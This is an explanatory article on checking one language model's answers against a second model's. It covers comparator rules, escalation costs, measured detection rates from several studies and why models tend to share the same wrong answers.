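# Checking one AI model's answer against a second model's, and how to tell whether the check works

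## What a two-model check is and what it promises

In a two-model check, someone sends the same request to two AI models and compares their answers to decide how far to trust the first. If the answers agree, the first one is used. If they disagree, it goes to a person or a further check for review. The models are usually large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude that reply to text with text. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. The check is attractive because whoever runs it does not need to know the right answer.

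Suppose a customer bought a subscription on 31 January 2026, and the terms allow a refund for 30 days, counting from the day after purchase. A customer-service desk asks two models for the last day on which she can claim her money back. The correct answer is 2 March 2026. A model that counts the day of purchase as day one arrives at 1 March, and a model that treats 30 days as "a month" may arrive at 28 February. The desk will use the *first model*'s answer, and the *second model* supplies the comparison. The *comparator* is the rule, program or additional model that decides whether two answers agree. Here it is a program that tests whether two strings of characters match. The check has five possible outcomes.

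| Case | First model | Second model | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, judged the same | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 | agree |
| Both right, judged different | 2 March 2026 | 2026-03-02 | disagree |
| One right | 2 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | disagree |
| Both wrong and different | 1 March 2026 | 28 February 2026 | disagree |
| Both wrong and the same | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | agree |

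The desk has only the last column to judge by. "Disagree" may mean that one model miscounted, that both did, or that they wrote the same date in different formats. "Agree" may mean that both models are right or that both made the same mistake. A better comparator would recognize that 2 March 2026 and 2026-03-02 are *equivalent answers*, meaning that they give the same information for the purpose at hand. No comparator can detect a *shared wrong answer*, because the two answers are the same. Catching one requires a second model that makes different mistakes, or evidence from a source other than the two models.

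Comparators can also wrongly count different answers as a match. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) specifies a comparison rule under which a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" agrees with "2000-01-01" even if the source document supports only one of them. The check can then miss an error that only one model made.

### Comparing, reviewing and voting

"Cross-checking" one AI with another can mean any of three designs. In a comparison, which is the subject here, both models answer the request without seeing each other's work. In a review, the second model reads the first model's answer and criticises or rewrites it. In a poll, three or more models answer and the majority wins.

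A review suits long documents, which have no single value to compare, because a reviewer can object to a particular step or citation. But it produces an edited draft or a list of objections, and a lack of objections is hard to interpret. If the draft miscounts and gives 1 March with plausible reasoning, a reviewing model has to notice the miscount. A model that has never seen the draft has to work out its own date, and if it counts correctly, comparing the two dates will show that they differ.

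When two models give incompatible answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The desk could side with whichever model has the better record, but it presumably picked its first model on that basis already, so the disagreement only gives it a reason to look again. With three models, the desk can use a majority vote. Two answers of 2 March against one of 1 March suggest that 1 March is wrong, provided that the models tend to make different errors. If two models both make the mistake of counting the purchase day, they outvote the one that got it right.

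In Chejarla's data, taking the majority of three answers to each question raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.9%. The first answer came from one model, the second from the same model under a different prompt, and the third from a model of another family (another developer's line of models). When the second and third answers agreed with each other and contradicted the first, the first was wrong 79% of the time. When only one of them agreed with the first, the first was still wrong 45% of the time, despite having a two-to-one majority. A poll of three separate models might well do better, since two of the three votes here came from the same model.

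### From N-version programming to language models

The idea is older than language models. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write two or more programs from one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a decision routine compares their outputs. A two-model check is roughly the case of N = 2. *N-Version Programming*, a later paper presenting the method as a software design pattern, states that the method depends on the assumption that when a fault in one version is triggered, the other versions do not contain the same fault. Avizienis called it a conjecture that independent work would produce this result, and experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that the independence assumption does not hold. The method also needed several design teams, which made it impractical for an individual or a small group.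 That obstacle is mostly gone. In Chejarla's tests, at list prices, putting a thousand questions to one model cost about 7 cents, and adding a second model of similar size raised the total to about 14 cents.

Language models make the comparison harder in other ways. A model that writes prose can return different outputs for the same input, and their form isn't fixed in advance. An ordinary program normally returns the same output each time, in a form set by its specification.

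The trouble with repetition comes from how the text gets made. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, explain, the model computes a probability for each possible next token and then makes a weighted random choice among them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly that choice favours the likeliest token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

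$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

and as $T$ approaches zero the likeliest token wins every time.

Suppose for simplicity that a date is a single token, and that at temperature 1 the first model gives 2 March a probability of 0.6, 1 March 0.3 and 28 February 0.1. Two runs then give the same date with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the model disagrees with itself more often than not. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the chance of a repeat rises to about 0.65. A disagreement between two models may therefore reflect a real difference in what they tend to answer, or it may be a chance result that a second run would not reproduce, and agreement can be due to chance too.

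Chejarla set the temperature to zero for his comparisons, which should remove the randomness, but he still could not reproduce the generated answers on the hosted service that ran his models. Even a repeatable answer can be wrong. When Pinhanez and colleagues asked models each question of a multiple-choice test ten times, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong letter at least nine times on 18% of the questions.

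Wording also makes language models' answers harder to compare. Two programs that compute a refund deadline can both return a date field, and a comparator can test the fields for equality. Two language models may return a date, a sentence containing the date, or a paragraph that gives the date and then hedges it. They may also interpret the request differently. If the terms had not stated when the 30 days begin, 1 March and 2 March would both be defensible, and the disagreement would reflect the ambiguity of the desk's terms and conditions more than a fault in either model.

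### Current products and business use

Microsoft now sells two of the three designs in one product. On 30 March 2026 it announced two features for Researcher, the part of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that writes long research reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes how both work.

In Critique, one model plans the task, searches for material and writes a draft. A second model reviews the draft for the reliability of its sources, its completeness and the support for its claims, then produces an improved version. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Critique in Researcher* (2026), GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it. The Tech Portal reported that Microsoft was also trying the reverse. The user gets one report, with no count of agreements between the models.

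In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model work at the same time, and each writes a complete report. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) calls the two reports independent. A third model, the comparator, then summarises where they agree and where they diverge, including differences of magnitude and interpretation. The comparator does not vote, and its summary triggers no automatic action; the user reads it and decides.

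Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten domains. Compared with Researcher running on a single model, the version with Critique gained 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, graded the reports against a rubric for each task. The average gain in accuracy also does not show how many errors the reviewer let through. The same post gives no test results for Council, although Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Researcher Council* (2026), presents the feature as a way to make "high-stakes decisions with greater confidence". Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on how often the two models agree on something false.

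Many people run the comparison by hand. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that some UK business leaders surveyed by the research company GWI use one AI to check the output of another. In the same survey, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The headline calls the habit "an accident waiting to happen". That may be right, but the 56% figure cannot establish it, because it doesn't show whether the leaders who cross-checked made more or fewer bad decisions than the rest.

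Databox (2026), a vendor of business analytics software, asked business users in June how they verified AI answers. The most common method, at 37%, was to ask a different AI the same question, while 15% gave the same AI the same prompt again. Only 23% recalculated the numbers from the source data. Recalculation is by far the strongest check for a figure in a sales report because it does not depend on any model's output, but it is also the slowest. The main argument for a two-model check is that, if it works, people can reserve recalculation for the answers that need it.

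### Basic measures

To find out whether it works, someone has to know the right answers for at least a sample of requests. Those answers are the *ground truth*. Suppose that a clerk at the refund desk works out 100 deadlines by hand and then runs the check on the same 100 requests, with these (invented) results:

| First model | Second model | Comparator | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right, same wording | agree | 82 |
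| right | right, other wording | disagree | 3 |
| right | wrong | disagree | 5 |
| wrong | right | disagree | 4 |
| wrong | wrong, different date | disagree | 2 |
| wrong | wrong, same date | agree | 4 |

To *escalate* a request is to pass it to a person or a further check instead of acting on the answer. The desk escalates all 14 disagreements and acts on the other 86 requests automatically, so its *automated share* is 86%. Eight of the 14 escalations are *false alarms*, disagreements in which the first model was right. Three of these come from the wording and five from the second model's mistakes. The other six escalations catch real errors. The desk also acts on four wrong answers that both models gave. The error rate among the automated answers is 4 in 86, or 4.7%, compared with 10% if the desk had trusted the first model on every request.

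The 86% agreement rate doesn't show how well the check works. If the second model were a copy of the first and repeated its answers exactly, agreement would rise to 100%, but the check would catch no errors.

Chejarla's measurements show the same trade-off at scale. He ran eight openly available models on 6,000 questions (arithmetic, multiple choice and short factual answers). The procedure acted on the first model's answer only if two other answers agreed with it, one from the same model under a different prompt and one from a model of another family. It acted on 70% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all the first model's answers. Per thousand questions, the first model gave about 236 wrong answers, and the procedure acted on 38 of them (16%). The reviewer would receive roughly 299 questions and find that the first model was right on about 101 of them.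 Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a wrong answer does, which differ between a refund desk and a hospital pharmacy.

The last measure is for checks that produce a score, such as a degree of suspicion, instead of a plain yes or no. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a check with only two verdicts it reduces to simple arithmetic:

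$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{share of wrong answers flagged} - \text{share of right answers flagged})$$

The refund desk flags 6 of 10 wrong answers and 8 of 90 right ones, which gives about 0.76.

In Chejarla's tests, the first model's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.663. Asking the same model again at a temperature of 0.8 and comparing the answers raised this to 0.754, and comparing with a model from another family raised it to 0.819. (Both comparisons used stated confidence to break ties; without it, the comparison with the other family scored 0.776.) So the second model added something that a second run of the first did not. But AUROC measures only how well a check ranks answers, and a desk also has to choose where in the ranking to stop reviewing. The procedure with two checking answers scored 0.852 and still let 38 wrong answers through in every thousand questions.

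## Running the check: the steps and a measured example

Before the refund desk can run a two-model check, someone has to decide which model's answer to use, what the comparator compares, and what to do when a model returns nothing usable. Chejarla's *Anchor and Check* specifies all of this in enough detail for a programmer to build the check, and measures how well it works. The paper is a single-author preprint that tests eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on questions with short answers. Its figures may not carry over to the largest commercial models, and they have little bearing on long reports.

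### The procedure

At the desk, the procedure would run like this:

1. Decide which model's answer the desk will use. Chejarla calls that answer the *anchor*. The second model's answer can stop the desk from acting on the anchor, but it never replaces it.
2. Declare the field to compare, here the last refund date. The comparator ignores everything else the models write, including their reasoning.
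3. Send the request to both models with the temperature at zero. The calls can run at the same time. In Chejarla's timings the median wait rose from 0.69 seconds for one call to 0.99 seconds for two.
4. Apply an equality rule chosen in advance for that type of field. For numbers, Chejarla's rule strips currency symbols and thousands separators and tolerates a difference of one part in a million. For short text it ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and then demands an exact match, so "The Nile" matches "nile" but "Yale" does not match "Yale University".
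5. Return one of the five outcomes in the table below.
6. Use the first model's answer if the outcome is "agree", and escalate everything else.
7. Store a record of the answers, the rule, the outcome and the action.

| Outcome | First model's answer | Second model's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | usable | usable and equivalent | use the first model's answer |
| Disagree | usable | usable but different | escalate |
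| Single fallback | usable | unusable | escalate |
| Flagged single fallback | unusable | usable | escalate |
| Invalid | unusable | unusable | escalate |

An answer is usable if the program can read it and the declared field contains a value of the right type. Unlike the cases in the previous section, these outcomes depend only on what the desk can see. The last three exist because models sometimes refuse to answer or ignore the requested format, and a poorly written program can count a missing answer as a lack of objections. In Chejarla's runs, only 0.18% of the first models' answers remained unreadable after one attempt to repair the format.

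The procedure also returns a confidence figure. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 100. If the answers agree, the procedure reports the first model's figure, and if they disagree, it reports the lower of the two. For example, with figures of 90 from the first model and 60 from the second, it reports 90 if their dates match and 60 if they don't. Agreement therefore never raises the reported confidence above the first model's figure, though that figure may itself be inaccurate.

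The choice in step 1 involves a small trade-off between accuracy and error detection. In each of Chejarla's pairs, using the more accurate model's answer instead of its partner's raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. It also lowered AUROC by 0.4 to 4.1 points (a point here is 0.01), because the weaker partner was worse at detecting the stronger model's mistakes.

The record in step 7 should hold both raw answers, the names of the models and prompts, the settings, the time, and the version of the equality rule. The desk can then reconstruct any decision and test a new rule on old requests without paying for new answers. If it finds that its comparator has been treating 2026-03-02 and 2 March 2026 as different, it can count how many past escalations the mistake caused. A stricter rule may turn some past agreements into disagreements, and Chejarla recommends reviewing those cases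 without overwriting the old record.

Stored answers can also expose errors nobody was looking for. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that runs many models on the same applications and stores every model's result for each unit of work. In one migration task, the team tried a second model only to save money. The two models disagreed on one unit, which led the team to the first wrong translation it had unknowingly accepted.

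### Design of the test

Chejarla took 1,000 questions from each of six public test sets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain questions with short factual answers. Eight models from four families each answered all 6,000 questions, giving 48,000 evaluations. Before computing any results, Chejarla paired each model with one of similar size from another family. Each model served as the first model, with its partner as the second.

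The previous section gave two of the results: an AUROC of 0.819 for comparison with another family and 0.754 for comparison with a second run of the same model. The harder competitor is *semantic entropy*, which draws several answers from one model, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers scatter over the groups. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

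$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates this with four answers to a question about the capital of Canada: Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Toronto again. The three groups hold a half, a quarter and a quarter of the answers, so the entropy is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. This high entropy is a correct warning, since the capital is Ottawa. But if a model answered "Toronto" all four times, the entropy would be zero, and the method would give this wrong answer the best possible score.

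In Chejarla's tests, semantic entropy with five samples reached an AUROC of 0.824. That was half a point higher than the two-model check, too small a lead to show which is better (the 95% interval puts the two-model check between 1.3 points behind and 0.4 points ahead). The two-model check needed two calls instead of five and cost 14 cents per thousand questions instead of 35. Semantic entropy also needs more comparisons, and their number grows with the square of the number of answers (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025), so that ten answers form 45 pairs.

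Chejarla then computed semantic entropy on samples pooled from both models. With two samples from the first model and one from the second, the AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.849, higher than the 0.829 from ten samples of a single model. Chejarla concludes that the source of the calls matters more than their number.

In those figures, Chejarla graded semantic entropy on the answer that won the vote among the samples, but the refund desk is committed to the first model's answer. When he instead graded the methods on how well they detected errors in that fixed answer, ten samples from one model scored higher than three pooled samples, 0.835 to 0.819. With equal numbers of samples, pooling still always helped, by between two and three points.

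Chejarla's account of how the design changed makes the result more credible. His original method, a second run of the same model, is the one that now does worst. In an early comparison, that method could use stated confidence to break ties, but semantic entropy could not. Once both could use it, his method trailed semantic entropy by seven points, so he looked for a better source of second answers. Because a design revised this way might suit only the data used to revise it, he ran the finished design on 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test set that had played no part in his choices. The two-model check scored 0.752 there, and five-sample semantic entropy scored 0.734.

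In an independent comparison, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared simple agreement between two models' answers with semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Agreement had the higher AUROC on MMLU (0.756 against 0.611) and GSM8K (0.898 against 0.728). On TriviaQA, its AUROC was higher when the models could read a supporting text and slightly lower when they couldn't. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The figures are averages over only those pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points, so a desk that already uses its best model as the first model shouldn't expect results this good.

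### Results per thousand requests

Chejarla reports what happens when each method acts only on unanimous answers, and his percentages convert into counts per thousand questions:

| Check | Calls | Automated | Of these, wrong | Escalated | Of these, wrong | Of these, right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again, temperature 0.8 | 2 | 840 | 114 | 160 | 122 | 38 | $0.14 |
| Second model | 2 | 762 | 59 | 238 | 177 | 61 | $0.14 |
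| Semantic entropy, five samples | 5 | 725 | 57 | 275 | 174 | 101 | $0.35 |
| Second model and another prompt | 3 | 701 | 38 | 299 | 198 | 101 | $0.21 |
| Second model, both with two prompts | 4 | 662 | 28 | 338 | 208 | 130 | $0.28 |

(Semantic entropy uses the answer that won the vote, so its errors add up to 231 instead of 236.)

Without a check, 236 of every thousand answers used would have been wrong. Comparing with a second model reduces that to 59. The reviewer receives 238 questions and finds an error in about three out of four. Asking the same model again costs the same and sends the reviewer fewer questions, but leaves nearly twice as many wrong answers in use (114). Semantic entropy misses about as many errors as the two-model check but sends the reviewer 40 more correct answers.

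### The share of agreed answers that are wrong

Of the 762 automated answers, 59 (7.7%) were wrong, averaged over six very different sets of questions. Three quantities determine the percentage for any one set: the first model's error rate, $e$; the chance that the second model gives the same wrong answer when the first is wrong, $c$; and the chance that it agrees when the first is right, $g$.

At the refund desk, the first model got 10 of 100 dates wrong and the second repeated 4 of them, so $e$ is 0.10 and $c$ is 0.4. Of the 90 correct dates the comparator matched 82, so $g$ is about 0.91. In general, the two models agree on a right answer with probability $(1-e)g$ and on a wrong one with probability $ec$. Among the answers on which they agree, the share that is wrong is therefore

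$$\frac{ec}{(1-e)g + ec}$$

For the desk this gives 0.04 / (0.82 + 0.04), or 4.7%, as before.

Chejarla measured all three quantities for each set of questions. The last two columns of the table show, for comparison, how often the same model repeated a wrong answer when it was run again or given a different prompt. The share in the fifth column comes from the formula.

| Questions | First model wrong ($e$) | Second model repeats the error ($c$) | Second model agrees if first is right ($g$) | Agreed answers that are wrong | Same model again repeats the error | Other prompt repeats the error |
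|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.4% | 32% | 97% | 1.8% | 46% | 43% |
| SVAMP | 5.7% | 30% | 97% | 1.8% | 43% | 39% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.9% | 41% | 97% | 2.6% | 77% | 49% |
| MMLU | 19.5% | 44% | 90% | 10.6% | 72% | 54% |
| TriviaQA | 31.4% | 22% | 83% | 10.8% | 46% | 37% |
| NQ-Open | 73.8% | 19% | 67% | 44% | 41% | 27% |

On a thousand GSM8K problems, the first model gets 54 wrong, and the second repeats about 17 of those errors. The first model gets 946 right, and the second agrees on about 918 of them. So the two agree on about 935 answers, and a little under 2% of those are wrong. On a thousand NQ-Open questions, the first model gets 738 wrong, and the second repeats 140 of those errors. The first model gets 262 right, and the second agrees on 176 of them. So the two agree on 316 answers, and 44% of those are wrong.

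It would be natural to conclude that the second model is a worse check on NQ-Open. The formula shows otherwise once it is in terms of odds, meaning wrong answers per right answer:

$$\text{odds of an error after agreement} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{c}{g}$$

The second model affects the result only through the fraction $c/g$, which multiplies the odds of an error when the two models agree. The fraction is about 0.33 on GSM8K and 0.28 on NQ-Open, so agreement cuts the odds to about a third of their starting value on GSM8K and slightly lower on NQ-Open. The results differ so widely because the first model started with about one wrong answer for every 18 right ones on GSM8K, and nearly three wrong for every right one on NQ-Open. Odds that start high may therefore still be high after agreement. If $c$ equals $g$, as with a second model that is a copy of the first, the fraction is 1 and agreement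 changes nothing.

These percentages are approximate because each entry is an average over eight models, and applying a formula to averages doesn't necessarily give the average of the formula's results. The error seems small for the test as a whole. The same arithmetic applied to the six rows gives about 761 agreements and 59 shared wrong answers per thousand questions, while Chejarla measured 762 and 59 directly. The error could be larger for a single set of questions or a single pair of models.

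Strict grading probably also inflates the 44%. Chejarla graded the factual questions against lists of accepted answers. If both models give a correct answer in a wording that isn't on the list, the grader counts a shared error where there was none, which raises both $e$ and $c$. The comparator's exact matching raises the share further, because it counts two right answers in different words as a disagreement, which lowers $g$. Someone would have to regrade the agreed answers by hand to find out how much of the 44% is real.

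Even so, the figures range from 2% to 44%, so a desk can't assume the overall 7.7% applies to its own requests. NQ-Open supplied a sixth of the questions but about 23 of the 59 wrong answers in use. Even with the same pair of models, a desk's results will depend heavily on how hard its requests are.

The second run of the same model did so badly because it repeated many of the first run's errors, as the last columns of the table show. On the multiple-choice questions it repeated more than 70% of them, whereas a model from another family repeated just over 40%. (The next section explains why models from different families still share so many errors.) However, a model from another family also agrees less often with right answers. On TriviaQA it confirmed 83% of them, while a second run of the same model confirmed 91%.

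### Adding a third answer

In Chejarla's three-answer procedure, the additional prompt makes the first model approach the question differently. He reversed the order of multiple-choice options, asked for the equations before the result in arithmetic problems, and asked for the key fact before the answer to factual questions. Answers to the additional prompt are often slightly less accurate. Asking for equations first, for example, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 94.6% to 89.9%. This doesn't harm the answer that is used, because it still comes from the original prompt.

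Requiring three matching answers instead of two keeps another 21 wrong answers per thousand questions from being used. It also sends 61 more questions to review, 40 of which had been answered correctly. The third call adds about 7 cents. A fourth call, which gives the second prompt to the second model, removes another 10 errors and adds 39 reviews, so the benefit shrinks with each additional call.

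### Repeating the run

To measure how much the hosted models' answers vary even at temperature zero, Chejarla repeated 9,600 of his evaluations. The first model's answer changed in 7.7% of them, ranging from 2.4% to 12.3% depending on the model. The decision to automate or escalate changed in 5.5%. The decision can stay the same when an answer changes, for instance if the first model moves from one wrong answer to another and the second still disagrees.

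*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* traces this kind of variation to how the computation runs. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. That order can depend on how many requests the server processes in the same batch. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

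A check that relies on deliberate randomness is less steady. When the second answer was a fresh sample from the same model at temperature 0.8, 11.6% of the decisions changed. With five-sample semantic entropy, 9.9% changed.

### Earlier designs

Chejarla says he did not invent these checks. The closest earlier design is SAC³, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *SAC3* and built around two weaknesses of asking one model the same question repeatedly. The number 3691 is prime, but when they asked GPT-3.5 whether it was, the model answered no, wrongly listing 7 and 13 as divisors, and answered no again when they repeated the question. The same model answered yes when they asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, and a second model answered the original question correctly.

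SAC³ therefore rephrases a question up to ten times, asks both models these versions, and scores how often the replies contradict the original answer. On 500 questions about prime numbers, half paired with a correct answer and half with a false one, rephrasing alone raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because every number in the set was prime. The right answer was always "yes" and the false one always "no", so a model that said "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly.

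The results on open questions are more useful. On one set, HotpotQA, repeated sampling scored 0.742, rephrasing 0.813, and rephrasing with a second model 0.880. On another, drawn from real search queries, the check with the second model scored 0.727, below the 0.772 from rephrasing alone. In another of their tests, on US senators, rephrasing the questions to the first model caught 97.0% of the false answers. The two second models caught only 21.0% and 45.6%, because they refused many of the questions. Under Chejarla's rules, an answer can't be used automatically if the second model refuses, so each of those questions would have gone to a person.

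In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) examined how much error detection could improve using only one model's own samples. They estimated the limit by training a neural network to predict errors from how well the samples matched one another, and found that existing methods already came close to it. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, even in some cases where the second model was weaker.

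To reduce the extra computation, they call the second model only when it seems necessary. The procedure first draws ten answers from the first model and measures how much they differ. It accepts the answer if they differ very little and flags it as false if they differ a great deal. If the difference falls in the middle range, it draws ten answers from the second model and compares the two sets. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, this saved between 13.5% and 28% of the calls to it while keeping 95% of the improvement in AUROC. The saving is modest, and setting the thresholds requires questions with known answers.

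A more serious objection is that this procedure skips the second model when the first gives the same answer every time, which a confidently wrong model also does. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. A second model is therefore informative in the cases where the staged procedure doesn't consult it.

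Chejarla tried a version of the staged procedure, drawing three samples from the first model and calling the second only if the samples differed. This version averaged 3.46 calls per question and had an AUROC of 0.805, below the 0.819 from calling both models once. The result suggests that anyone who can afford three calls per question should make one of them to another model from the start. It isn't a full test of what Xue and colleagues proposed, because Chejarla used his own cut-off instead of tuned thresholds.

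### What to do with disagreements, and what it costs

Calls to small models are so cheap that the reviewer's time usually dominates the bill. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the prices of the two calls, $d$ is the share of requests escalated, and $R$ is the price of a review, the average cost per request is

$$a_1 + a_2 + dR$$

Suppose a review costs one dollar and always finds the right answer. A thousand requests then cost 14 cents in calls and $238 in reviews. With the second model's answer, reviewers correct 177 errors, at about $1.35 each. The third answer adds $61 in reviews and corrects another 21 errors, at about $2.90 each. Errors corrected by adding a fourth answer cost about $3.90 each. If an uncorrected error in a refund date costs a business $2, the business should stop at two answers. A hospital pharmacy would probably want all four, and might review every request even when the answers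 agree.

Settling disagreements by vote improved accuracy only slightly. Whenever the two models disagreed, Chejarla drew five more samples from the first model and used the answer that won the vote. Per thousand questions, about 177 of the disputed answers were wrong. The vote corrected about 19 of them and replaced about 8 right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of about 11.

Asking other models works better than sampling the same model more times. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), two inexpensive models answer every problem. If they agree, the system accepts the answer, and if they disagree, it calls a panel of four. The system matched the accuracy of using the full panel every time, at an average cost close to that of two calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 28.8% for repeated samples from one model using the same number of calls.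 But a panel that gets most of the questions wrong can't replace a reviewer, even if the system matches its accuracy at a lower cost.

The saving also depends on most requests being easy. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) analyses systems in which several smaller models answer first and a larger one takes over when they disagree. If the smaller models disagree often, the operator pays for both stages on most requests. In the worst case, with two first-stage models that each cost as much as the larger one, the operator pays three times as much as for the larger model alone.

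Another option is to have the second model read the first model's answer without writing its own. This takes less computation, because reading takes a single pass through the model, while writing takes one pass per token. A model can compute how likely it would have been to produce each token of a given text, and Gorbett and Jana used low probabilities as the sign of disagreement. On MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, this did almost as well as comparing two answers, with an AUROC of 0.749 against 0.756. On GSM8K, where the models reason through several steps, its AUROC was only 0.623, against 0.898 for comparing answers. The method also needs the second model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. For arithmetic like the refund date, the desk should have the second model write its own answer.

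## Choosing a second model that makes different mistakes

A second model helps only if it tends to be right, or wrong in a different way, when the first model is wrong. The simplest estimate of how often that happens assumes the models' mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of requests would then both be wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%. In some of those cases the wrong answers would differ and a comparison would catch them, so the expected number of undetected errors would be fewer than 10 per thousand requests.

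Real pairs do much worse. Chejarla's second models repeated between 19% and 44% of the first models' wrong answers, depending on the questions.

### Shared difficulty

Two models' errors are not independent when some requests are harder than others for both. Suppose that 800 of a thousand refund requests are routine and 200 are awkward, for example because the period runs past a leap day. Each model gets 2.5% of the routine requests and 40% of the awkward ones wrong, which makes 20 + 80 = 100 errors, or 10% overall. Within each group the two models err independently, so they are both wrong on 0.5 of the routine requests (2.5% of 2.5% of 800) and 32 of the awkward ones (40% of 40% of 200). The total is 32.5 double errors, more than three times the 10 expected if their errors were independent across all requests.

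Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee put this argument in general form in 1985, for programs that separate teams write from one specification. If $q$ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input, then over all inputs

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{mean}(q^2) = (\text{mean } q)^2 + \text{variance}(q)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the refund example it is 0.0225, and adding 0.01 gives the 3.25% above. So two teams can work in complete isolation and still fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts Eckhardt and Lee's reason for expecting uneven difficulty. A specification is finite and sometimes ambiguous, and programmers with similar training tend to misread it in the same places.

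John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. Programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in certain geometric calculations.

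Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and were shared by programs written in different languages and by different agents.

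Redundancy still helped, cutting failures by about two thirds. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But a rough calculation from their figures suggests that if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs in a million. Nearly all of the 131 failures therefore occurred because the programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

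*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and a vote among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt, so asking a different model is probably a better way to get a second opinion than rewording the question.

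### How often language models give the same wrong answer

These programming experiments count two programs as failing together if both outputs are wrong, whether or not they match. For a two-model check, the relevant figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across pairs was 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%. Most questions there have ten options, and random choice among the wrong ones would give 13%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm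 matched more often than chance.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A desk could have picked that pair because the models came from different companies, and comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of these shared mistakes.

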